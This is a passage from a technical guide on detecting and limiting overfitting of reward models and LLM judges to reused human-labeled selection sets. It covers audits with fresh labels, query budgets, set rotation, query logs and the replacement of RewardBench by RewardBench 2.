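1. Freeze the winner, an early baseline and the scoring code before anyone sees a fresh label.
2. Draw new cases by the original recipe, with the same prompt sources, policy version, sampling settings and filters.
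3. Ask people from the same pool of labelers to judge them under the original instructions, with the same number of votes per pair.
4. Score the winner and the baseline on both sets.
5. Subtract the winner's lead over the baseline on the new cases from its lead on the old ones.

Suppose the winner scores 74% on the old set and the baseline scores 69%. On the new cases, they score 70% and 68%. The winner's lead has shrunk from five points to two, so the audit estimates three points of inflation. The winner's score fell by four points, but the baseline's also fell by one, which suggests that the new cases are slightly harder.

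The baseline should be a version that the old set didn't help select, because a baseline that has also overfitted the old set will hide some of the winner's inflation. The invented team's best checkpoint from round one would be a poor choice, since its score was probably inflated by about 1.5 points. The last checkpoint of the first run is a better choice if the training length was fixed in advance.

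*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) uses a similar comparison to detect inflated benchmark scores, whatever the cause, including choosing hyperparameters on the benchmark. It scores about twenty reference models, rather than a single baseline, on the original benchmark and a similar new one, then fits a curve that predicts the original score from the new one. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the new benchmark, so the curve predicts 37% on the original. The model actually scores 72% there, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

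Using several baselines helps because harder cases may not lower every score by the same amount, as the replicated image tests showed. A team that saved a dozen early checkpoints could fit a line through their scores instead of subtracting a single baseline. ConStat flagged 98% of the models that its developers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions or rephrased copies of them, but it would probably detect the smaller effects of ordinary tuning less often.

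### How redrawing cases can create a gap

It is hard to match a new test set to the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, examined why scores fell on the new ImageNet test set. Its creators had tried to match the old images by selection frequency, the share of annotators who thought an image fitted its label. But with only ten annotators per image, the measurements were noisy, and the new images came from a pool with more doubtful labels, so many of the selected images had scored well partly by luck. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

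The same thing can happen with preference pairs. Suppose a team keeps only pairs on which three labelers agree. On a clear pair, each labeler picks the better answer 90% of the time, so all three agree 73% of the time. On a toss-up, they agree 25% of the time by chance. If 80% of the original pool is clear, 92% of the pairs that pass the filter are clear. If only 40% of the new pool is clear, 66% of the pairs that pass are clear, even though every pair in both filtered sets has a unanimous label.

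A judge that agrees with the label on 75% of clear pairs and half of the toss-ups would fall from 73.0% on the old set to 66.5% on the new one without any overfitting, because the new set has a larger share of toss-ups. A baseline that gets 71% of the clear pairs right would fall by 5.5 points. Comparing the judge's lead over the baseline on each set therefore removes most of the apparent overfitting, but the lead still shrinks by about one point. Drawing both sets from the same original pool would prevent this.

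### How many fresh labels an audit needs

If the old and fresh sets each have 1,000 pairs and the winner agrees with about 72% of the human labels, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000), or 2.0 points. If 10% of pairs are discordant, meaning that only one of the winner and the baseline matches the label, the winner's lead over the baseline has a standard error of about one point on each set. The difference between the two leads then has a standard error of 1.4 points.

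The table shows how likely the audit is to detect an average inflation of two points with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The old set has 1,000 pairs in every row.

| Fresh pairs | Standard error, winner's score alone | Standard error, lead over baseline | Chance of detection, using the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5 points | 1.7 points | 31% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 41% |
| 2,000 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 50% |
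| 5,000 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 57% |
| Unlimited | 1.4 | 1.0 | 64% |

More fresh labels can't fully solve the problem, because the old set is also a small sample. Even without reuse, the winner's lead on 1,000 pairs would typically be about a point too high or too low by chance. To detect two-point inflation 80% of the time, a team would need about 3,100 pairs in each set. An audit with 1,000 pairs that finds no inflation is therefore good evidence against five-point inflation but weak evidence against two-point inflation.

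Comparing leads is more precise than comparing the winner's scores alone only if the two judges are fairly similar. If the winner agrees with the human labels on 72% of pairs, the advantage disappears once the judges differ on about 20% of pairs, which could easily happen when the baseline is an old reward model and the winner is a new judge. Comparing leads still corrects for harder cases, but a somewhat later baseline might make it more precise if the old set didn't influence that baseline's selection.

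A team can also save labels by running both judges first and sending people only the pairs on which the judges differ. When the judges agree, the label can't change one judge's lead over the other. With this method, 1,000 labels would cover about 10,000 fresh pairs, which raises the chance of detection from 41% to 60%. However, it doesn't measure the winner's overall agreement with people, and labelers who see only disputed pairs may judge them differently. Mixing in some ordinary pairs would help with both problems.

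Auditing many judges makes false alarms more likely. *MathConstruct* (2025), a math benchmark, compared models' scores on its original problems and on rephrased versions. One of twelve models scored 4.0 points lower on the rephrased set, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. This drop would be significant in a single test, but not after a Bonferroni correction for twelve tests.

### Separating overfitting from changed answers and labelers

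By the time of an audit, the policy may write different answers and the vendor may employ different labelers. If the team labels only the current policy's answers and finds that the winner's lead has shrunk, it can't tell which change was responsible.

Even a grader that has never overfitted can become less accurate when the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that unlimited training data on earlier answers may not prevent this. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) notes that people often can't label enough new answers during training.

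To distinguish overfitting from the effect of changed answers, the team can run both the old and the current policy on the same new prompts and have people label both sets of answers. The team can then check whether the winner's lead holds on new examples of the original kind, using the old policy's answers, and whether it also holds on the kind of answers the judge now has to score, using the current policy's. If the team divides 1,000 fresh labels equally between the two sets, the chance of detecting a two-point inflation falls to 31%.

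To check the labelers, the team sends out a sample of old pairs again, mixed with the new ones so that the labelers can't tell which are which. Engstrom and colleagues did this with old and new ImageNet images. The average selection frequencies originally reported were 71% for the old images and 73% for the new ones. In the mixed task they were 85% and 81%, so the new images scored almost five points lower instead of two points higher. If the team had measured only the new images again and compared them with the old images' original scores, they would have mistaken a change in the labeling task for a difference between the images.

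Some new labels will differ from the old ones even if nothing has changed. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed only 56% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive. The check should therefore compare how often new labels match old ones with how often the original labelers matched each other. With 200 relabeled pairs and 75% agreement between new and old labels, the standard error is about three percentage points, so the check can detect only large changes.

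Relabeling old pairs can also show that the winner has learned labeling mistakes, because it may lose credit for mislabeled pairs when another person labels them correctly. Together, these checks give four measurements of the winner's lead. The numbers below are invented.

| Cases | Labels | Winner | Baseline | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 74.0% | 68.0% | 6.0 points |
| Old | New | 73.0% | 68.0% | 5.0 |
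| New prompts, old policy | New | 70.5% | 67.5% | 3.0 |
| New prompts, current policy | New | 66.0% | 64.5% | 1.5 |

The lead falls by one point after relabeling. Since the baseline's score doesn't change, the winner has probably fitted some mistakes in the old labels. The next drop, of two points, suggests overfitting to the old cases, and the last, of 1.5 points, suggests that the winner's advantage doesn't carry over well to the current policy's answers. With 1,000 pairs in each row, chance could explain any one of these drops, so the team should use the breakdown only to decide what to check next.

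| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both scores fall on new cases from the old policy, but the lead holds | The new cases are harder |
| The lead holds on relabeled old cases but shrinks on new cases from the old policy | The winner has overfitted the old cases |
| The lead shrinks on relabeled old cases, and the baseline's score is steady | The winner has fitted mistakes or habits in the old labels |
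| Both scores change on relabeled old cases | The labelers or their reading of the instructions changed |
| The lead holds on the old policy's new answers but shrinks on the current policy's | The policy's answers have changed |
| The lead holds everywhere | Large overfitting is unlikely, but an inflation of a point or two is possible |

Several of these problems can occur together, and their patterns aren't always distinct. For example, if the new labelers share the baseline's preference for short answers, the winner's lead will shrink on relabeled cases even though the winner never fitted any labeling mistakes. Reading the pairs on which the old and new labels differ is often the quickest way to find the cause. The short-prompt test described earlier can also warn of overfitting, but it doesn't measure agreement with people on new cases.

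A judge that passes every check may still be a poor source of reward, as Landesberg's best-of-four results showed earlier. In a smaller test on fresh answers from a single policy, the overall correlation was higher (0.70), but the judge achieved only 2.2% of the possible improvement over random picking. Landesberg's results suggest that best-of-four selection becomes useful when the correlation among answers to the same prompt reaches about 0.4. A team can measure this within-prompt correlation during the audit by having people grade several of the current policy's answers to each new prompt.

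## Setting a query budget and rotating the labels

A team with 6,000 human labels and twelve training rounds could use 1,000 labels for development, two sets of 2,000 for selection and 1,000 for a final check. The first selection set would serve rounds one to six and the second rounds seven to twelve. If the scoring program returns only one bit per candidate, then with 95% confidence every winning judge's score is within 5.8 points of its true value. A single selection set of 4,000 would lower that margin to 5.2 points, but one leak could ruin it for the rest of the project, and by round twelve it would contain answers of a kind the policy no longer writes.

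### Dividing the labels

| Set | Labels | When people label it | Who can read it | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 1,000 | Before round one | All developers | None |
| First selection set | 2,000 | Before round one | Labelers and the scoring program | 24 queries, 4 improvements |
| Second selection set | 2,000 | After round six | Labelers and the scoring program | 24 queries, 4 improvements |
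| Sealed set | 1,000 | After round twelve | Labelers only, until the final check | One use |

The team doesn't have to buy all 6,000 labels at the start. If it waits until after round six to label the second selection set, it can use the answers the policy writes by then. Waiting also protects the sealed set, since labels that don't exist yet can't leak. A team that already owns all 6,000 labels can divide them at random in the same proportions, but its second selection set will be as old as its first, so rotation will protect only against leaks. In either case, all pairs that share a prompt belong in the same set.

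Developers can read the 1,000 development pairs to see where the judge disagrees with people. A judge that agrees with people on 68% of them makes 320 errors, plenty for a few rounds of rubric writing, and the first selection set adds 2,000 more pairs once it is retired. Moving 500 pairs from development to selection would lower the guaranteed error only from 5.8 to 5.4 points.

On each selection set, the first query goes to the judge already in use. It counts as an improvement automatically, as the one-bit bound requires. That leaves 23 new candidates, or almost four per round, and three promotions. By the fourth improvement there are 1,771 possible histories. Dividing the 5% error rate among the eight improvements on both sets gives a half-width of

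√(ln(2 × 1,771 / 0.00625) / 4,000) = 5.8 points.

To be able to promote a judge in every round, a team needs seven improvements per set, which raises the half-width to 6.7 points.

The 1,000 sealed pairs give the final score a margin of error of about 2.8 points. Doubling the sealed set would reduce the margin to 2.0 points, but taking the extra labels from the selection sets would raise their half-width to 6.6 points. A team that plans to publish the final score might still prefer the larger sealed set. The choice among these sizes is a matter of judgment, although the half-widths follow from a theorem.

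The exact proportions may not matter much. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) studied how to divide labels when a team combines the verdicts of several judges. They used one block of labels to rank the judges, a second to fit the rule that combines them, and a third to choose among the fitted panels, with a default ratio of 1:2:1. They tried three other ratios on four datasets, with the total fixed at 500 to 1,400 labels, and the squared error of the chosen panel's predictions changed by at most 0.002. However, they used each block for a single purpose and didn't reuse it over many rounds.

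If the team builds its own panel, it should fit the panel on labels from the development set. It could use 250 pairs to rank the judges, 500 to fit the panel and 250 to choose a version, then submit the finished panel as one query. It should probably use a simple rule to combine the judges' verdicts. Seven judges that each answer A, B or tie can produce 2,187 combinations, too many to estimate separately from 500 pairs. Zhu and colleagues found that in 16 of 20 comparisons, simple weighting had a lower error than estimating each combination separately, although only 11 of the differences were statistically clear.

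### Reusing one set or splitting it

Suppose a team has 5,000 selection labels and plans 50 queries. The table compares three ways of using the labels, each with 95% confidence that all its intervals contain the true values.

| Arrangement | Improvements allowed | Largest half-width |
|---|---|---|
| One set of 5,000, with 50 queries | 7 | 4.7 points |
| Five sets of 1,000, with ten queries each | 2 per set | 6.4 |
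| Fifty sets of 100, with one query each | Not applicable | 19.5 |

The first row is the bound that Bertran and colleagues calculated. The second uses the same formula, with nine possible histories on each set and the 5% error rate divided among ten improvements. The third has only one possible history per set, but 100 labels are too few for a precise score.

*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) gives a formula for the number of labels a team needs if it draws a new test set for every model. For T models, a tolerated error of ε and a failure probability of δ, the total is T ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²). Fifty models and a tolerated error of five percentage points require about 76,000 labels, while the strictly one-bit set needs about 4,400.

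These calculations assume independent pairs from a source that doesn't change during the project. The one-bit rows also require budgets fixed in advance and no leaks. The fifty-set arrangement has wide intervals, but it gives an interval for every candidate and lets the team see every exact score. The one-bit arrangements give intervals only for candidates that set a record. The five-set arrangement also uses one query per set on the current judge, which leaves 45 new candidates instead of 49.

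A team can also replace the set whenever a candidate passes. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that tests each new version of a model and returns "pass" or "fail". Suppose it tests whether the accuracy of each of 32 versions exceeds a fixed level, with a tolerance of five points and 99.99% reliability. If the developers see every result and keep using the same set, they need 6,279 labels. If they replace the set at the first pass, each set needs only 2,536, because every earlier answer on it must have been "fail". They then need two sets, or 5,072 labels, if one version passes, and 7,608 labels if two pass. Replacing the set after every pass therefore saves labels only if passes are very rare, in this example no more than one in 32 versions.

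Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical for many of their users because they assume each label takes two seconds. If reading and comparing two long answers takes two minutes, even 6,000 labels take 200 hours.

### Why rotation may still be right

One large set is the better choice by this calculation, but only while the assumptions hold. At least one assumption will probably fail in a project with twelve rounds.

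Leaks of the kinds described earlier are hard to rule out over twelve rounds. Some are minor. For example, allowing for one exact score in the budget raises the half-width on the 5,000-pair set from 4.7 to 5.5 points. But if somebody reads the actual cases, the team can no longer usefully count the possible histories. A leak in round four affects the remaining eight rounds if the team uses a single set, but only two under the rotating plan, or none if the team replaces the set immediately.

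The policy's answers also change between rounds, so a holdout set goes out of date. A score on the second set has a slightly wider confidence interval than a score on a single large set, but it is based on more recent answers. Labels also go out of date when the labeling guidelines are revised. If the team tells its labelers in round five to stop rewarding length, a judge that follows the new instructions will lose points on the old labels.

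*The Everlasting Database* (Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that can answer an unlimited number of queries by buying new data when it needs them. It holds two labeled sets of equal size. As long as a candidate's scores on the two sets are close, it returns one of the scores with a little noise added. If the scores differ by more than half the tolerated error, or if the program has reached a limit on the number of answers, it replaces both sets with newly bought ones, each three times as large, and releases the old ones for any use. The paper proves that, with high probability, every answer the program ever gives is accurate, however the users choose their queries.

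This proves that retiring a set, releasing its labels and starting again with new ones is sound, but not that it is practical for a small team. Keeping the error within five points at 95% confidence requires about 63,000 labels in the first purchase alone. With 6,000 labels, the error could be guaranteed only to stay within about 16 points.

Woodworth and colleagues also charge every user a small query fee that falls over time, but a user whose query forces an early replacement pays for the new labels. The cost of M queries grows only with the logarithm of M if nobody adapts to earlier answers, but with about √M for a group whose queries depend on each other. A company with several teams sharing one set could similarly give each team its own query allowance and charge replacement labels to the team whose queries required them.

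The three systems were designed for machine learning in general, not reward training specifically. Renggli and colleagues demonstrated theirs on eight successive versions of a program that recognizes emotions in messages. Replacing the selection set after six rounds, rather than four or eight, is therefore a matter of judgment. A team whose policy changes quickly should rotate sooner. But rotating every round would require twelve sets of 333 pairs, and the half-width would be about 11 points even if each set allowed only four new candidates and one promotion.

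### Counting queries

The cost of a query depends on how many different answers the program could have given. If each answer can take *a* values, 49 earlier answers allow up to a⁴⁹ histories, and the half-width for the fiftieth candidate is

√((49 ln a + ln(2/δ)) / 2n),

where δ is the share of the 5% error rate given to each score. The table applies this to 50 candidates and 5,000 labels, except for the first row, which repeats the tighter bound for a limited number of improvements.

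| What developers see for each candidate | Half-width |
|---|---|
| One bit, with at most seven improvements | 4.7 points |
| One bit, with no limit on improvements | 6.4 |
| One of five warning levels | 9.3 |
| One bit for each of five criteria | 13.4 |
| The exact score | 20.6 |

Although these are worst-case figures, they are useful as a price list.

A sweep uses one query for every setting the program scores, even if the program reports only the winner, because any of the settings could have won. If the team tries twenty learning rates on the selection set and learns only which one, if any, beat the incumbent, that counts as twenty queries and at most one improvement. If the team instead runs the sweep on the development pairs and submits only the winner, it uses one query.

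Each checkpoint counts separately against the query budget, even when several come from the same run. Training scripts often plot accuracy on a holdout set every few hundred steps. If that set is the selection set, each plotted point is an exact score and counts as a query, even if no one intended to use it. A repeat query about the same checkpoint doesn't count if the program returns its stored answer. If a judge's verdicts can differ each time and the program scores it again, that counts as a new query because the judge could score higher by chance.

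Separate scores for helpfulness, safety and other criteria each count as an answer. Five yes-or-no answers per candidate make 32 possible combinations, so the half-width in the table more than doubles. The team can avoid most of this increase by deciding in advance how to combine the criteria into one bit, as described earlier.

A holdout set needs far fewer labels if developers never see the test results. One setting in the system of Renggli and colleagues accepts every new version and sends the test result to an address the developers can't read. Testing 32 versions this way takes 2,536 labels instead of 6,279. A result that a developer saw but claims to have ignored still counts against the query budget, because nobody can check that claim.

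These counting rules follow from the theorem. The hypothetical team in the first section used 96 queries in three rounds, so at that rate it would use 384 in twelve. The plan allows 48, so the team would have to score its sixty first-round checkpoints on development pairs and send only the best few to the selection set.

### Keeping a query log

The log records every use of a selection set, including accidental ones. The entries below are invented.

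| Round | Who | What they submitted | What came back | What changed | Cases seen | Queries / improvements so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scoring program | The judge in use | Starting record | Nothing | No | 1 / 1 |
| 1 | Reward-model team | The best of 20 runs on the development pairs | Not improved | Team dropped the run | No | 2 / 1 |
| 2 | Training script | Ten checkpoints from one run | Checkpoint 7 improved | Team promoted it | No | 12 / 2 |
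| 3 | Judge developer | A new rubric | Not improved | Developer rewrote the clause on length | No | 13 / 2 |
| 4 | Labeling manager | Nothing | Twelve pairs, shown in a meeting | Two people edited the rubric | Yes | Set retired |

The last entry matters most, even though nobody requested a score. Two people changed the rubric after reading twelve selection pairs, so later judges may fit those pairs in ways the bits don't measure. The team should start using its second selection set early. That set will then have to last eight rounds instead of six on the same 24 queries, which allows about three new candidates per round.

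The formula doesn't use the column that records what changed, but a team can use it to investigate a failed check. If a judge's gain disappears on new labels, the team can look in the log to see which decisions led to the gain.

The scoring program should log each query automatically, because a log kept by hand will miss some. The program should also be the only way to reach the labels. Hubis and colleagues built a system in which developers can read all the validation data, but only labelers can open the encrypted test set. They assume that labelers and developers don't share information outside the system, and a team should make that a written rule. When an automated agent develops the judges, a rule in its prompt isn't enough. Bertran and colleagues kept validation cases out of the agents' workspace and let the agents reach them only through a scoring command.

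Developers can also overfit a development set. Hubis and colleagues describe a program that compares each new model's scores on the open development set and a hidden set. The gap between the two scores shows how far developers have overfitted the open set, and the program reports it to them as one of five warning levels. The gap between the hidden score and the true one is unknown, so the program keeps it below a limit by restricting how often developers use the hidden set. Instead of five levels, a team with few labels could ask for a single bit, such as whether the development score is more than five points too high, and count that as another answer toward its query budget.

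### When to retire a selection set

| Reason to retire the set | Basis |
|---|---|
| The team has used its last query or its last improvement | Theorem |
| A developer or an agent has read selection cases, or has seen scores the budget didn't allow for | Theorem and experiment |
| The winner's lead shrinks on new cases | Significance test, with a cutoff set by judgment |
| The policy's answers have changed | Experiment, with a cutoff set by judgment |
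| The labeling guidelines have changed | Judgment |
| Six rounds have passed | Judgment |

The guarantee covers only the budgeted number of queries, so the team can't add five more to test a promising new judge. It can buy a new labeled set and test the judge on that.

The rule about reading cases is strict because open access to validation cases let the agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiment overfit badly. A person glancing at twelve pairs is much less serious. A team might reasonably remove those pairs and carry on, but its guarantee would then depend on an assumption about what the person learned.

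When the team changes sets in round six, it can also check whether the winner's score on the first set was inflated. The program compares the winner's lead over an early baseline on both sets and reports only whether the lead has shrunk by more than two points. Counting this one-bit report raises the second set's half-width from 5.8 to 5.9 points. If a tenth of the pairs in each set are discordant, the change in the lead has a standard error of one point. The check then gives a false alarm about 2% of the time and detects a three-point inflation 84% of the time. Since the second set holds newer answers, a failed check could also mean that the winner doesn't handle them as well. In either case, the team should test the judge it used before the winner on the new set, which uses one query.

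A team can partly check whether its cases are out of date without any labels because, as Renggli and colleagues point out, measuring how often two models disagree requires only their outputs. Suppose the judge in use and an early baseline disagree on 10% of the 2,000 selection pairs, but on 18% of 2,000 pairs of the current policy's answers. The standard error of that difference is about 1.1 points, so the answers have clearly changed in a way that affects grading. If the two rates are similar, the answers may still have changed in a way that affects both judges equally, so it is also worth having someone read fifty current answers before each round.

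### Linking old and new scores

Scores on the second selection set are not directly comparable to scores on the first, so when the team switches sets, it runs the incumbent on both. If the incumbent scores 71% on the first set and 68% on the second, adding three points to a score on the second set gives a rough equivalent on the first.

The link is imprecise because, with 2,000 pairs in each set, the three-point shift has a standard error of about 1.5 points. That is good enough to chart progress over twelve rounds, but not to decide whether a new judge is better than an old one. To decide that, the team should run both judges on the new set, where sampling errors largely cancel.

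The incumbent is also a biased anchor because the team chose it using the first set. As in the audit described earlier, an early baseline helps distinguish a drop caused by overfitting from one caused by harder cases. If the baseline falls by only two points, the scale has probably shifted by two points, and the incumbent's score may have been a point too high.

The program can calculate the anchors' scores on the new set immediately, but it should keep them hidden until that set retires. By the theorem, showing the incumbent's exact score before the search begins raises the half-width from 5.8 to 7.2 points, because the score can take 2,001 possible values. Developers lose nothing by waiting, since they can act on "improved" or "not improved" without the exact scores. The choice of anchors doesn't follow from the theorem and is a matter of judgment.

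### What to do with retired labels

Retired labels are still useful. Renggli et al. and Woodworth et al. both release them to developers, which doesn't weaken the guarantee for the next set as long as the new cases are independent of the old ones.

Labels can move from a sealed set to a selection set, then to development data, and finally to training data. They cannot move back, because nobody can remove what the developers or the model have already learned from them. If somebody opens a sealed set early, it can become a selection set if only a score was revealed and the team counts that score as a query.

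In the twelve-round plan, the team retires the first selection set, which has 2,000 labels, after round six. The team might then use half of the labels for development and half to train the next reward model, keeping pairs with the same prompt in the same half. That model's accuracy on the training half will be a poor measure of its accuracy on new cases, so developers who want to read its errors will need the other half.

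If the labeling guidelines have changed, the old labels may teach the reward model a preference the team no longer wants. Before training on them, the team can ask labelers to rejudge a sample of 200 under the new guidelines. If too many verdicts change, it is better to keep the old labels for people to read and not train on them. The threshold depends on how often two labelers normally disagree.

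### How RewardBench gave way to RewardBench 2

Public benchmarks need replacing for the same reasons as private sets. RewardBench, the first widely popular benchmark for reward models, has 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse answer. Developers could see its data and compare their scores on it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results after policy training. That finding rests on few models, but it is a good reason to look for a new test, whatever its cause.

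*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished questions that people had asked a chatbot. The researchers checked the prompts against twenty common language model evaluations to rule out overlap. In most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark, but we can't treat this drop as an optimism gap because the task is harder. Random guessing gets 25% with four answers instead of 50% with two. If a reward model ranks the good answer above any one bad answer 90% of the time, and the three comparisons are independent, it ranks the good answer first 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. That is a 17-point drop without any overfitting. Real comparisons are not independent, so the format probably has a smaller effect than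 this, but the new prompts and skills also make the test harder.

Scores on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.97 across 17 reward models. The benchmarks rank these models in nearly the same order, so the old benchmark's ranking is unlikely to have come mainly from accidents of its sample. The correlation doesn't rule out overfitting.

Malik and colleagues trained all 17 models themselves, in a controlled comparison of base models, data and settings. But overfitting through repeated selection should appear mainly in models whose developers used RewardBench scores to choose them. A correlation is also unaffected by inflation that is equal for all the models. Even with a correlation of 0.97, if the models' scores have a standard deviation of five points, a typical model is about 1.2 points away from the score that its result on the other benchmark would predict, and a late round of judge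 development may be decided by a difference half that size.

The more relevant evidence comes from reward models built by other developers. Their scores on the two benchmarks were less strongly correlated, which Malik and colleagues read as a possible sign of "metric capture", meaning that developers had fitted their models to the first benchmark. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Leading models probably have similar scores on the old benchmark, which would lower the correlation even without overfitting. The outside models also include both prompted judges and trained reward models, and the new format may affect the two kinds differently.

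To measure overfitting, someone would have to write new cases by the original RewardBench recipe, with two answers per prompt and the same kinds of questions. They could then compare models whose developers had tuned on the old benchmark with models whose developers had not. Malik and colleagues changed the recipe on purpose because they wanted a better benchmark. A team replacing its own selection set has the same choice. If it changes the prompts, format and guidelines at once, it may get a better test, but it won't learn how much the old set inflated its scores. Labeling 500 extra pairs by the old recipe would give a rough estimate.

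Higher scores on a new benchmark also don't necessarily lead to better policies. When Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, very low scores predicted weaker policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones when they suited the policy. Policies did much worse when the reward model came from a different base model or had been trained on different prompts, even if it had a top score. By contrast, the new benchmark's scores correlated at 0.87 with results when 113 reward models picked the best of sixteen answers. A team that uses its judge for training should therefore draw its next selection set from the answers of the policy it is training.

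Repeated collection is easier for a team with a steady source of human verdicts. The human-preference part of *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* consists of 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote continually. According to the paper, the collection can be repeated at any time to keep up with new models and changing preferences and to limit the damage from leaked data. A company whose users compare answers in its own product could do the same, though users voting quickly may apply different standards than trained labelers.
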